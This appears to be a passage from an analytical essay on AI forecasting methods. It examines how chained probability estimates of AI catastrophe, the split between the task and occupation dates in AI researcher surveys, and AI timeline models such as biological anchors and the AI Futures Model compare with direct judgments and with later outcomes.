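| Way to survive | Chance if the earlier ones fail | Share of all futures |
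|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 63% |
| Better methods make them safe | 70% | 19% |
| People shut them down after a near miss | 60% | 4.9% |
| The systems can't overpower humanity | 20% | 0.6% |
| None of these | | 2.6% |

Nearly two thirds of the total depends on ordinary training, so that number is the most worth debating. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that today's models are friendly and that more of the same training may keep them that way. Harms replies that they only look friendly because they are too weak to do much harm, and that training on human approval teaches a model to tell people what they want to hear.

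The blogger and Harms may have meant different things by ordinary training. The blogger referred to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Harms took this literally and put the chance that developers would make meaningful use of RLHF to build a superintelligence below 70%. A reader pointed out that the blogger probably meant current safety methods in general, and Harms conceded that much of the criticism might not apply. But if the blogger did mean safety methods in general, a failure of ordinary training would rule out more of the known methods, which adds to the case for lowering the 70% for "better methods".

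The stages also combine the chance that people build the technology with the chance that it kills them. The blogger's 10% for never building it covers the indefinite future and includes a worldwide ban. Harms objects to counting a possible ban as a reason for optimism, because the book under review was written to argue for one. A forecaster can avoid the problem by estimating the risk if people do build the systems. That risk is 2.9% on the blogger's numbers and 7.9% by 2070 on Carlsmith's. These are the right figures to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and both are far lower than that claim implies.

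### When each step is itself uncertain

Froolow, a health economist, argued in 2022 that AI risk is probably much lower than people who worry about it believe, because multiplying uncertain probabilities gives a lopsided distribution. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed someone builds the AI and excluded deliberate misuse. Froolow then simulated 5,000 forecasters by picking a random respondent's answer for each step, and multiplied each simulated forecaster's answers together.

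About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, although roughly 5% were above 50%. The median is low because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers to other steps can't make up for it, since no step can exceed 100%. A few large products raised the mean to about 9.6%. Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% came from averaging the log-odds.

This is a useful description of lopsided uncertainty. If most of the risk is concentrated in a few bad scenarios, we should find out early whether we are in one of them, and Froolow recommends that funders pay for that research. But the chance of a catastrophe is the mean of the possible risks, not the 1.6%. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, depending on facts that nobody knows yet. Averaging the log-odds gives 1.6%, but the mean is 10%, and if 1,000 planets were in this position, about 100 of them would suffer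 the catastrophe.

Some commenters defended Froolow's figure on the grounds that averaging log-odds can be a good way to combine several people's forecasts of one event. But each imaginary forecaster is a mixture of many respondents' opinions, not a person with a view of the whole problem, and the mixing removes any link between the steps.

As an extreme example, suppose one respondent says 10% for each of six steps and another says 99% for each. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. If an analyst instead picks one of the two respondents' answers at random at each step, the average product is 2.6%. Which figure is better depends on why the two disagree. If all their answers stem from differing views on one general question, such as how fast AI will advance, someone who finds the two equally credible should say 47%.

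Froolow found that the respondents' answers were only weakly correlated. Even so, multiplying each person's own answers gave a mean of about 17%, compared with 9.6% for the mixtures. Froolow thought an error of that size was acceptable when people disagree by factors of ten or more, but here it nearly halves the estimated risk.

### How stable are direct estimates?

Direct estimates of AI risk disagree too much to serve as a check on these products. In a forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, 88 superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and 29 specialists put it at 3%. The organizers encouraged participants to discuss their reasons and revise their estimates, but one participant later recalled that their group hardly argued.

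For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute tried again with two smaller groups, one concerned about AI and one skeptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The groups disagreed less about longer periods, so part of the gap is about when a catastrophe might happen rather than whether it will. Deadlines also affect staged estimates, and Carlsmith notes that a date later than 2070 would raise his 5% estimate.

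How people write their answers can matter more than any of this. In a survey the institute published in 2023, respondents who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other risks for comparison, such as being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

The survey asked about extinction from any cause. The second group saw comparison risks as well as a different format, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the format. The comparisons may have helped people express a very small probability that is hard to write as a percentage, or they may have led people to think of extinction as another rare accident. Either way, the effect is much larger than both the fivefold gap between the superforecasters' stated total and their multiplied medians and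 the gap between Kokotajlo's two numbers.

Most people can tell a 40% chance from a 65% chance, so splitting a question into steps and multiplying the estimates can give a small total without anyone having to choose between 0.1% and 0.0001%. This advantage disappears when a forecaster thinks one of the steps is nearly impossible. One of Good Judgment's superforecasters was certain that APS systems would be hard to make safe but gave only a 0.001% chance that they would then do $1 trillion of damage. The accuracy of that forecaster's total, 0.000002%, depends mostly on how well a person can judge a one-in-100,000 chance, and direct estimates also require judging very small chances.

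## Two dates from one survey of AI researchers

Forecasts of when AI will match people also depend on how the question is asked. In the October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,714 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, while 774 others gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2116. Earlier rounds produced similar gaps.

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Gap |
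|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Although the date for occupations seems less stable, the time left shrank by about a third for both dates between 2022 and 2023, from 37 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 years to 93 for occupations.

### Who answered what

The task question was about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupation question was about when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could feasibly do the work, not whether people would adopt them.

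The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two questions, so no one gave both dates and every respondent may have been consistent. But random assignment should give the two groups similar opinions, and the average of consistent forecasts is itself consistent. The groups were too large for chance to explain a gap of decades. Either many people would have contradicted themselves if they had answered both questions separately, or the groups thought they were forecasting different events.

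The gap also doesn't come mainly from how the survey team processed the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs and averaged the curves. In the raw answers, the median years for a 50% chance are still 50 years apart (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

| Median answer | Every task | Every occupation |
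|---|---|---|
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |

The exact year 2116 depends on how the researchers processed the answers. Half of the occupation group gave probabilities for set years. The latest was 50 years away, and the median answer for it was 10%. After 2073, the averaged curve for these people comes from the shape of the fitted curves, which all eventually rise to 100%. Some respondents in the other half wrote "never", which the researchers replaced with 100 million years. The date of 2116 is therefore best read as "much later than 2047, and perhaps not at all".

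### Why the answers might differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Besides the definitions, they point to two differences between the sets of questions. Only the task group read an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before their main question, people in the occupation group also estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated when that would happen.

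The missing instruction could matter if many researchers expect a war or some other disaster to set science back. By Adamczewski's recalculation, the occupation group's curve reaches 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2051, so it is at about 17% in 2047, when the task group's curve is at 50%. If a disruption ruled out full automation by 2047, the instruction could explain the whole difference only if the chance of avoiding a disruption were 17/50, or about one in three. Few AI researchers probably think a disaster of this kind has a two-in-three chance of happening by then.

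The same calculation also implies a 38% chance of disruption by 2110, when the recalculated curves stand at 80% and 50%. That is lower than the 66% it implies by 2047, but the chance that something has already happened can't fall over time. This objection doesn't apply to a disruption that only delayed progress, but the instruction probably explains at most a small part of the gap.

In their January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues suggested two more possible explanations, based on testing the questions. Some people may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Others may have taken "full automation" to mean that employers had replaced their workers, contrary to the question's wording.

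The survey's data don't favor the first idea. The occupations that respondents named as among the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), health care (56), management (49), and the arts, entertainment, sports and media (39). Apart from health care, most of this is desk work. Respondents who estimated when AI could wire a new house, a physical task, put it only 17 years away.

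The second idea, that respondents were thinking of adoption, has better support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the occupation forecast as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Specialists summarizing the survey read the question this way, so respondents, who spent a median of 16 minutes on the whole questionnaire, could have done so too. Adoption could easily come decades after feasibility.

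People may also think of a task as short and well defined, like transcribing a recording, and of an occupation as including judgment and responsibility that can't be written down as a list of tasks. The dates for single jobs fit this explanation, since the occupation group's 50% dates for surgeons and for AI researchers are both later than the task group's date for all tasks. So the step from single jobs to all jobs can't be the only source of the disagreement.

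### A resemblance to splitting

The occupation group considered some individual occupations before judging when all of them would be automated, and gave a much later date. This resembles the experiments in which people gave longer time estimates after listing the parts of a job. But the time a job takes is the sum of the times for its parts, while the date of full automation is the latest of the dates for individual occupations.

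Estimating the latest of many dates directly is hard for the same reason as estimating the chance that every step in a chain will succeed. Suppose five occupations each have a 50% chance of being automatable by 2047. If they are independent, the chance that all five are is about 3%. If they depend entirely on the same breakthrough, it is 50%. Someone who is asked about "every task" and thinks of a typical one will answer near the top of that range. Asking for separate dates for surgeons, AI researchers and one of the last jobs to be automated may correct this mistake. But it may also make people focus on the hardest job to automate that they can imagine, and forget that an AI able to do research could speed up the automation of everything else.

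Respondents may have based their date for automating all occupations on the occupation they expected to be automated last. Among those who gave years for set probabilities, the average 50% date for that last occupation moved about 32 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, leaving out the most extreme answers. Their date for all occupations moved about 38 years earlier, while their date for all tasks moved only 12.

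Still, the survey can't show how the sequence of questions affected the answers, because everyone in the occupation group answered the same sequence. The groups also differed in the definition they read and in the instruction about disruption. The task question used 10, 20 and 40 years, while the occupation question used 10, 20 and 50, a mistake carried over from earlier surveys. A clean test would give everyone the same definition and have a random half give dates for a few occupations first.

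### Asking for years or for probabilities

A second contradiction in the survey is easier to interpret, because the event and its definition stay the same. The researchers asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance of reaching it within 10 years, 20 years and so on. For the milestone of machines being able to do every task, respondents who gave years put the 50% date 17 years away, in 2040, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057.

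The well-known date of 2047 therefore combines two answers that differ by 17 years. The same kind of difference appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it also affects narrow questions. In Adamczewski's example, the median respondent who gave probabilities gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. About 85% of those who gave years put the 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate. One possible reason for the difference is that asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes the milestone will arrive, while asking for the chance within ten years invites people to answer 0%.

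The researchers made a third estimate of the date from respondents' experience of their own fields. Each respondent said which area of AI they had worked in longest, for how long, and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. The researchers then projected when the area would reach human level if progress continued at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations.

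This simple decomposition splits the date into a distance and a speed, and here it did not push the date later. The 19 years may even be too long. About 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said the first half. The printed formula, which divides the years worked by the share of the distance covered, also gives the time from when the person started, not from 2023. But the projection isn't quite a forecast of when machines can do every task, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level while machines remain far from that point.

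### Making the two curves agree

If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, the chance that they can do every occupation by a given year can't be lower than the chance that they can do every task by then. For 2047, the stated chances are 50% for tasks and about 17% for occupations, which breaks this rule by about 33 points. Coherentization changes the forecasts as little as possible to make them consistent, so it lowers the one for tasks and raises the one for occupations by equal amounts, putting both at about 33.5%.

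Applying the same correction to other years gives a new curve. The figures below combine the published dates with Adamczewski's recalculated ones, with straight lines between the known points.

| By | Every task | Every occupation | Corrected value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 31% | 10% | 21% |
| 2047 | 50% | 17% | 33.5% |
| 2110 | 80% | 50% | 65% |

A straight line between the last two corrected values crosses 50% in about 2080, and a smoother curve would probably reach 50% a few years earlier. Neither group gave a date near this.

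As promised, the correction improves the total score. The sum of the two squared errors falls by about 0.054 if machines can do neither every task nor every occupation by 2047, or if they can do both, and it falls by more if they can do every occupation but not every task. But if machines can do neither or both, one group's forecast gets worse. If they can do neither, moving the occupation group's forecast from 17% to 33.5% raises its squared error from 0.03 to 0.11. If they can do both, the task group's original 50% was better than 33.5%.

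The compromise also depends on choices that have nothing to do with AI. Weighting each respondent equally, instead of each group, gives 40% for 2047, because the survey's designers happened to put more than twice as many people in the task group. Averaging the two groups' log-odds gives 31%.

All of this assumes that the two questions should obey the rule. If respondents took the occupation question to be about adoption, then 50% and 17% don't contradict each other, and the correction distorts answers to two different questions. The survey also told respondents to assume that nothing would disrupt science when giving the 50%, but not when giving the 17%, so the rule applies directly to these figures only if the chance of a disruption is negligible.

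### A range of 2048 to 2103

Adamczewski proposes that people summarizing the survey combine the two groups and report a range. The combined curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103, so the summary would be that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

Combining the two dates into a single figure would stop writers from picking the one they like. Of the first 20 articles on Google Scholar that cited the survey, seven reported at least one of the dates. Six of these gave only the date for tasks and one gave both, so readers mostly see the earlier date.

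The combined curve resembles the nearest-consistent one, and its midpoint, 2073, is also a year that neither group gave. But the two curves are calculated differently. Adamczewski treats the questions as two wordings of one question, gives the groups equal weight, and uses the median respondent's probability at each year, whereas the original analysis used the average.

Taking the median makes the combined forecast look much more confident. In the original analysis, as recalculated, the probability rises from 20% to 80% between 2031 and 2110 for tasks and between 2051 and 2843 for occupations. The combined range covers only 55 years, fewer than either, even though it merges two groups who disagree. At early dates, most people give low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pull up the average but not the median. At late dates, the reverse happens. The median curve therefore rises more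 steeply and looks more certain without any new information about AI.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and moderate confidence in combining the groups. The full proposal also shows how much respondents disagree, which the short version leaves out. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. In a two-sentence summary, that spread and the two original dates are more informative than the range.

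### Forecasts that events have overtaken

The survey is now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in July 2025 Katja Grace wrote that its results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 round as the most recent large survey of experts.

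Some of the 2023 forecasts can already be compared with events. Each respondent also estimated when four of 39 narrower tasks would be feasible, so about 250 people considered each one. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

One task was to solve any one of a set of old open questions in mathematics without further human input. Examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Respondents put the 50% date 27 years away, in 2050. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution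 in 88 hours.

Whether this meets the condition about human input is debatable. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and a colleague, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed two months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits it jointly to Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, so it fits the survey's wording less well. Even so, 2050 looks far too late for the forecast's even-odds date.

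The order of the forecasts was also wrong. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve such a problem. AI Impacts gives the date for the novel as about 2030, and AI solved one of these problems four years before that.

One miss doesn't show that the whole survey leans late. A 50% date of 2050 leaves some chance of a result in 2026, and the Millennium problem attracts attention because its result came so early. Respondents had also come to think that many of the first forecasts were too early, since 15 of the 18 tasks in the survey since 2016 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. A fair score would cover all 39 tasks, including those that machines still can't do.

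The mathematics forecast was also slightly inconsistent with the rest of the survey. Respondents expected AI to be able to do every task by 2047, but not to solve a famous open problem until 2050. These dates contradict each other if solving the problem counts as one of the tasks, though one could object that it doesn't, since no human worker had solved it. Moving both dates to their midpoint would have made the forecast for the problem about a year and a half earlier, but that forecast was about 24 years too late.

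## AI timeline models built from parts, compared with overall judgment

The survey respondents who gave 2047 and 2116 mostly judged a whole event at once. Other forecasters estimate when each component of advanced AI will arrive, or how far some quantity has to grow and how fast it is growing, and then calculate a date from those estimates. Whether that date is too early or too late depends a lot on how they combine the estimates.

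### How dates combine

Suppose the arrival of human-level AI depends on a better learning method, cheaper chips, or both, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If AI needs both and they arrive independently, the chance of human-level AI by 2035 is 25%. If both come from the same breakthrough and arrive together, the chance is 50%. If either is enough and they arrive independently, it is 75%.

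The difference grows with the number of components. In the table, each component is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2025 to the start of 2045, independently of the others.

| Components | 50% date if AI needs all of them | 50% date if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2035 | 2035 |
| 2 | 2039 | 2030 |
| 5 | 2042 | 2027 |

An analyst who mistook five alternatives for five requirements would get a date about 15 years too late, even if every component forecast were right.

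Another mistake is to add up the median durations of stages that follow one another. Suppose a project has three stages, and an unfinished stage has a 21% chance of finishing in any given year. Half of such stages finish within three years, but one in ten takes ten years or more. The three medians add up to nine years, but the project has only a 34% chance of finishing by then. Its actual median is about 11.6 years, because a long delay in one stage adds more time than a quick finish in another saves. An analyst can avoid the error by simulating the project thousands of times, each time drawing a random duration for each stage and adding them up.

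One published model forecasts when engineers could scan a human brain and run it as software. It simulates separate dates for computing power, funding, scanning and neuroscience, then takes the latest. The result is a 50% chance by 2064. In a January 2023 review of AI timelines, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, points out that the model treats the four dates as independent, although rapid progress in scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. Linking the dates would bring the forecast forward. The model also covers only one route to human-level AI, which could arrive sooner by another route.

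### Ten steps to 2043

The clearest example of a late forecast built from required steps is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human costs, which they set at $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won prizes in forecasting tournaments.

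| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production expand massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
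| Delays caused by AI don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is 58%, and it would have to be 79% for the combined probability to reach 10%.

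The two also wrote that splitting the question gave a much lower probability than their own intuition did. They trusted the product more than their intuition.

They defended multiplying the probabilities against two of Yudkowsky's criticisms. They said they had kept the steps general, so that few alternative routes would fall outside the list, and had conditioned each number on a world already heading for transformative AI. Their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower without that assumption, but they also thought such a world faced a higher risk of war and regulation. The same framework gives 41% for 2100, which requires a mean of about 91% per step, so multiplying ten steps doesn't always produce a tiny probability.

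One critic objected that the first five steps are not separate requirements, because better algorithms can make up for expensive chips and smarter AI can work with cruder robots. The critic compared the calculation to judging whether the sum of five random quantities will be above its average by asking whether all five will be above theirs. If each is equally likely to be above or below its own average, the chance that all five are above is 1 in 32, but the chance that the sum is above is one half. Conditional probabilities don't fix this, since the sum can be high when some of the five are low. Sanders replied that the cost step already averaged over a wide range of computing needs. This accounts for some of the trade-offs, but not the one between AI and robots.

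Another critic noted that the 30% risk from war seemed to ignore an earlier step. Much of that risk concerned Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips. But the chain already assumes that the world has massively expanded chip production, which would probably make Taiwan less important. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might rest too heavily on where factories are today.

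The same critic noticed that the last five steps cover only setbacks. Other events could speed up progress, such as a race between governments, an investment boom, or a very expensive superintelligence that finds the missing breakthroughs. If each of these three has a 5% chance of putting a lagging world back on course, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. The critic accepted that a world that is off course may be decades behind, which would make catching up harder than falling behind. Sanders conceded that the estimate gave these cases no explicit probability and that including them leads to much higher numbers.

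The main disagreement was about how much AI will speed up AI research, which affects most of the steps. Sanders argued that if AI automated half the work of a company with 400 employees, the company could do the work of 800, which would be useful but not revolutionary. Critics expected a much larger speedup. If there is a 10% chance that they are right, and each of the first five steps has a 90% chance in that case, this case alone would add about 2.2 percentage points to the total, more than five times the published figure.

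### Models that extrapolate growth

Most other AI timeline models estimate how far AI has to go and divide that by the rate of progress. The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated the computation needed to train a transformative AI system by comparison with biology. The estimates ranged from the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, about 10²⁴ operations, to all the computation in the evolution that led to the brain, about 10⁵². Cotra weighted these possibilities and estimated when a developer could afford each, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. The result was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052.

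Such models are more sensitive to some inputs than to others. If training takes ten billion times more computation than developers can now afford, and the affordable amount grows tenfold every 2.5 years, the date is 25 years away. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 2.5 years, but if the affordable amount grows tenfold every 1.5 years instead, the date is only 15 years away. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, a discussion of the report is titled "Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project."

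More recent models start from measurements of AI systems. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later, as happens when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. A reader who mistook 2027 for the 50% date would therefore think the forecast was earlier than it was. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to discuss.

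The timelines forecast behind the story had two variants, which gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman coder" by 2027 and 2028. A superhuman coder is an AI that does AI companies' programming work better than their best engineers. One variant extended the trend in time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The other variant started from a benchmark, a standard test for AI, and added time to close the gaps between doing well on it and doing the job.

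The successor, the AI Futures Model, has three stages: automating coding, automating "research taste" (the skill of choosing which experiments to run), and the feedback from faster research to better AI. Each forecaster chooses a range for each input, and the model runs many simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI good enough at coding that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

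At first the model used only time horizons to forecast the date of this milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists two large weaknesses of that method: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and people disagree about whether the growth of the horizon will accelerate. "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (METR, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table shows the waiting time from November 2026 under different assumptions about the required horizon and the growth trend.

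| Horizon an automated coder needs | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 9 months | 9 months |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 17 months |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 34 months | 23 months |
| Longer than any number of hours | Never | 36 months |

In the right-hand column, infinitely many doublings fit into three years, so a forecaster who assumes accelerating growth gets an early date no matter how demanding the requirement is. The same measurements are consistent with dates from 2027 to never.

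Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They preferred uplift. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. A present uplift of 1.7x would lengthen the wait by less than three months. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the forecasters derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, would shorten it by six months.

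Kokotajlo felt more confident because the three methods gave nearly the same date. But the same person had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the forecasters admitted they might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views.

Three months later, new evidence suggested that the model's forecast of AI progress was too slow. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3x to 3x), and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 below 4%.

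They responded by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. These gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" by February 2027, meaning one that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The estimate rests on simulations that the model had treated as unlikely. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2x in May, the date moved later. Most of their simpler extrapolations gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one gave mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, particularly METR's report and Anthropic's figures on its own staff, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

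METR's estimate of a doubling in the pace of AI research by late 2026 supports the critics in the dispute about 2043 who expected large effects from automating that research. It doesn't show how quickly robots or chip factories will multiply.

### What the authors themselves believed

Several forecasters have published both their model's forecast and their overall judgment. The table combines dates from several of their posts.

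| Forecast | Model | Author's own judgment | Judgment compared with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2043 (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) | 0.4% | Intuition much higher, no figure | More likely |
| Transformative AI (Cotra) | 2052 | 2040 | Earlier |
| Superhuman coder (Lifland, April 2025) | 2027 and 2028 | 2030 | Later |
| Automated coder (Lifland, January 2026) | About mid-2030 | Early 2032 | Later |
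| AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work (Lifland, January 2026) | About mid-2036 | January 2035 | Earlier |
| Automated coder by January 2030 (Halstead, August 2026) | 70% | 60% | Less likely |

The adjustments go in both directions. Lifland and Halstead pushed the coding dates later because a model may miss obstacles, such as a shortage of training data. Lifland moved the last milestone earlier because the model leaves out factors that could speed up progress, such as AI accelerating chip design or the wider economy.

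Cotra's two dates are not a clean comparison of the two methods. The 2040 date came in 2022, two years after the report, and still relied on the same model, according to Epoch AI. By then, Cotra had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and become more confident that enlarging existing systems would be enough. The Astral Codex Ten discussion raises the possibility that social pressure, without any intent to deceive, kept the first date later than it should have been. Cotra attributed the changes largely to further thought and conversation.

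The authors' judgments also depend on their models. Lifland's 50% date for human-level AI moved to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the AI 2027 model gave shorter timelines than expected. It moved to 2033 in July 2025, partly after corrections to that model, and to 2035 in November 2025 after the first results from its successor. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the forecasters had moved their dates for the same level of AI earlier by about a year and a half. These dates reflect forecasters' adjustments to a model's output, so they can't be used to infer what the forecasters would have predicted without a model.

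Adjusting a model's forecast by judgment doesn't reliably make it more accurate. In August 2026, Lifland was glad to have chosen 2030 for the superhuman coder instead of the model's earlier date. By November, Lifland and all the co-authors expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone, in 2027. If they are right, the model's date for the superhuman coder was closer than Lifland's.

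### Models compared with other people's judgments

In its 2023 review, Epoch AI compared five models with five judgment-based forecasts from surveys, forecasting groups and individuals. Its staff weighted each by how much they trusted it. The weighted average had a 50% date of 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgment-based forecasts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 8% | 27% | 54% |
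| Five judgments | 25% | 57% | 88% |

This gap looks like strong evidence that models tend to predict later dates. Epoch AI averaged the models' probabilities but the judgments' log-odds, though this difference in method doesn't explain much of the gap. Averaging the models' log-odds as well gives about 24% by 2050, even further from the judgments' 57%.

Most of the gap between the models and the judgments comes from the kind of model. Two of the five models, with 44% of the weight, hardly use current evidence about AI. One treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed attempt and estimates how likely the next attempt is to succeed. The other is based on how often the world economy has shifted to a much faster way of producing things. Both reach a 50% chance of advanced AI only after 2100. Cotra's model, which has half of the weight and is the one that breaks AI development itself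 into parts, gave a date only seven years later than the judgments. The judgments also came from different people, who often had different definitions of advanced AI in mind.

Direct forecasts have not converged since then. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a standing panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their occupations, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047.

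Even this forecast has two steps. By the chain rule, an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all make a 40% chance by 2050. Experts gave a 75% conditional chance by 2065, which makes 60%. The overall 50% date is therefore around 2057, so anyone who quotes 2050 without the condition makes the forecast sound about seven years earlier than it is. (The product of two median answers is only a rough guide to the median person's product.)

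Other direct forecasts give much earlier dates. In a 2025 AI Digest survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts, the median forecast was 2030 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a stricter standard than the panel's, because it includes physical work. The two groups both answered without a formal model, yet their forecasts differ by 20 years, which is as large as many of the gaps between models and judgments.

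### Track records

Researchers can score short-range forecasts of AI progress once the outcomes are known. Epoch AI checked the 2025 survey's median forecasts for the end of that year.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering (RE-Bench, where 1 equals human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
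| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The revenue forecast can be treated as a small decomposition, because many respondents reasoned from a starting figure and a growth rate. The survey gave an outdated starting revenue of $4.7 billion. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, so the starting point was too low by a factor of 1.36. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, but it grew by a factor of about 4.75, so the growth estimate was too low by a factor of 1.4. Multiplied together, these errors made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.9.

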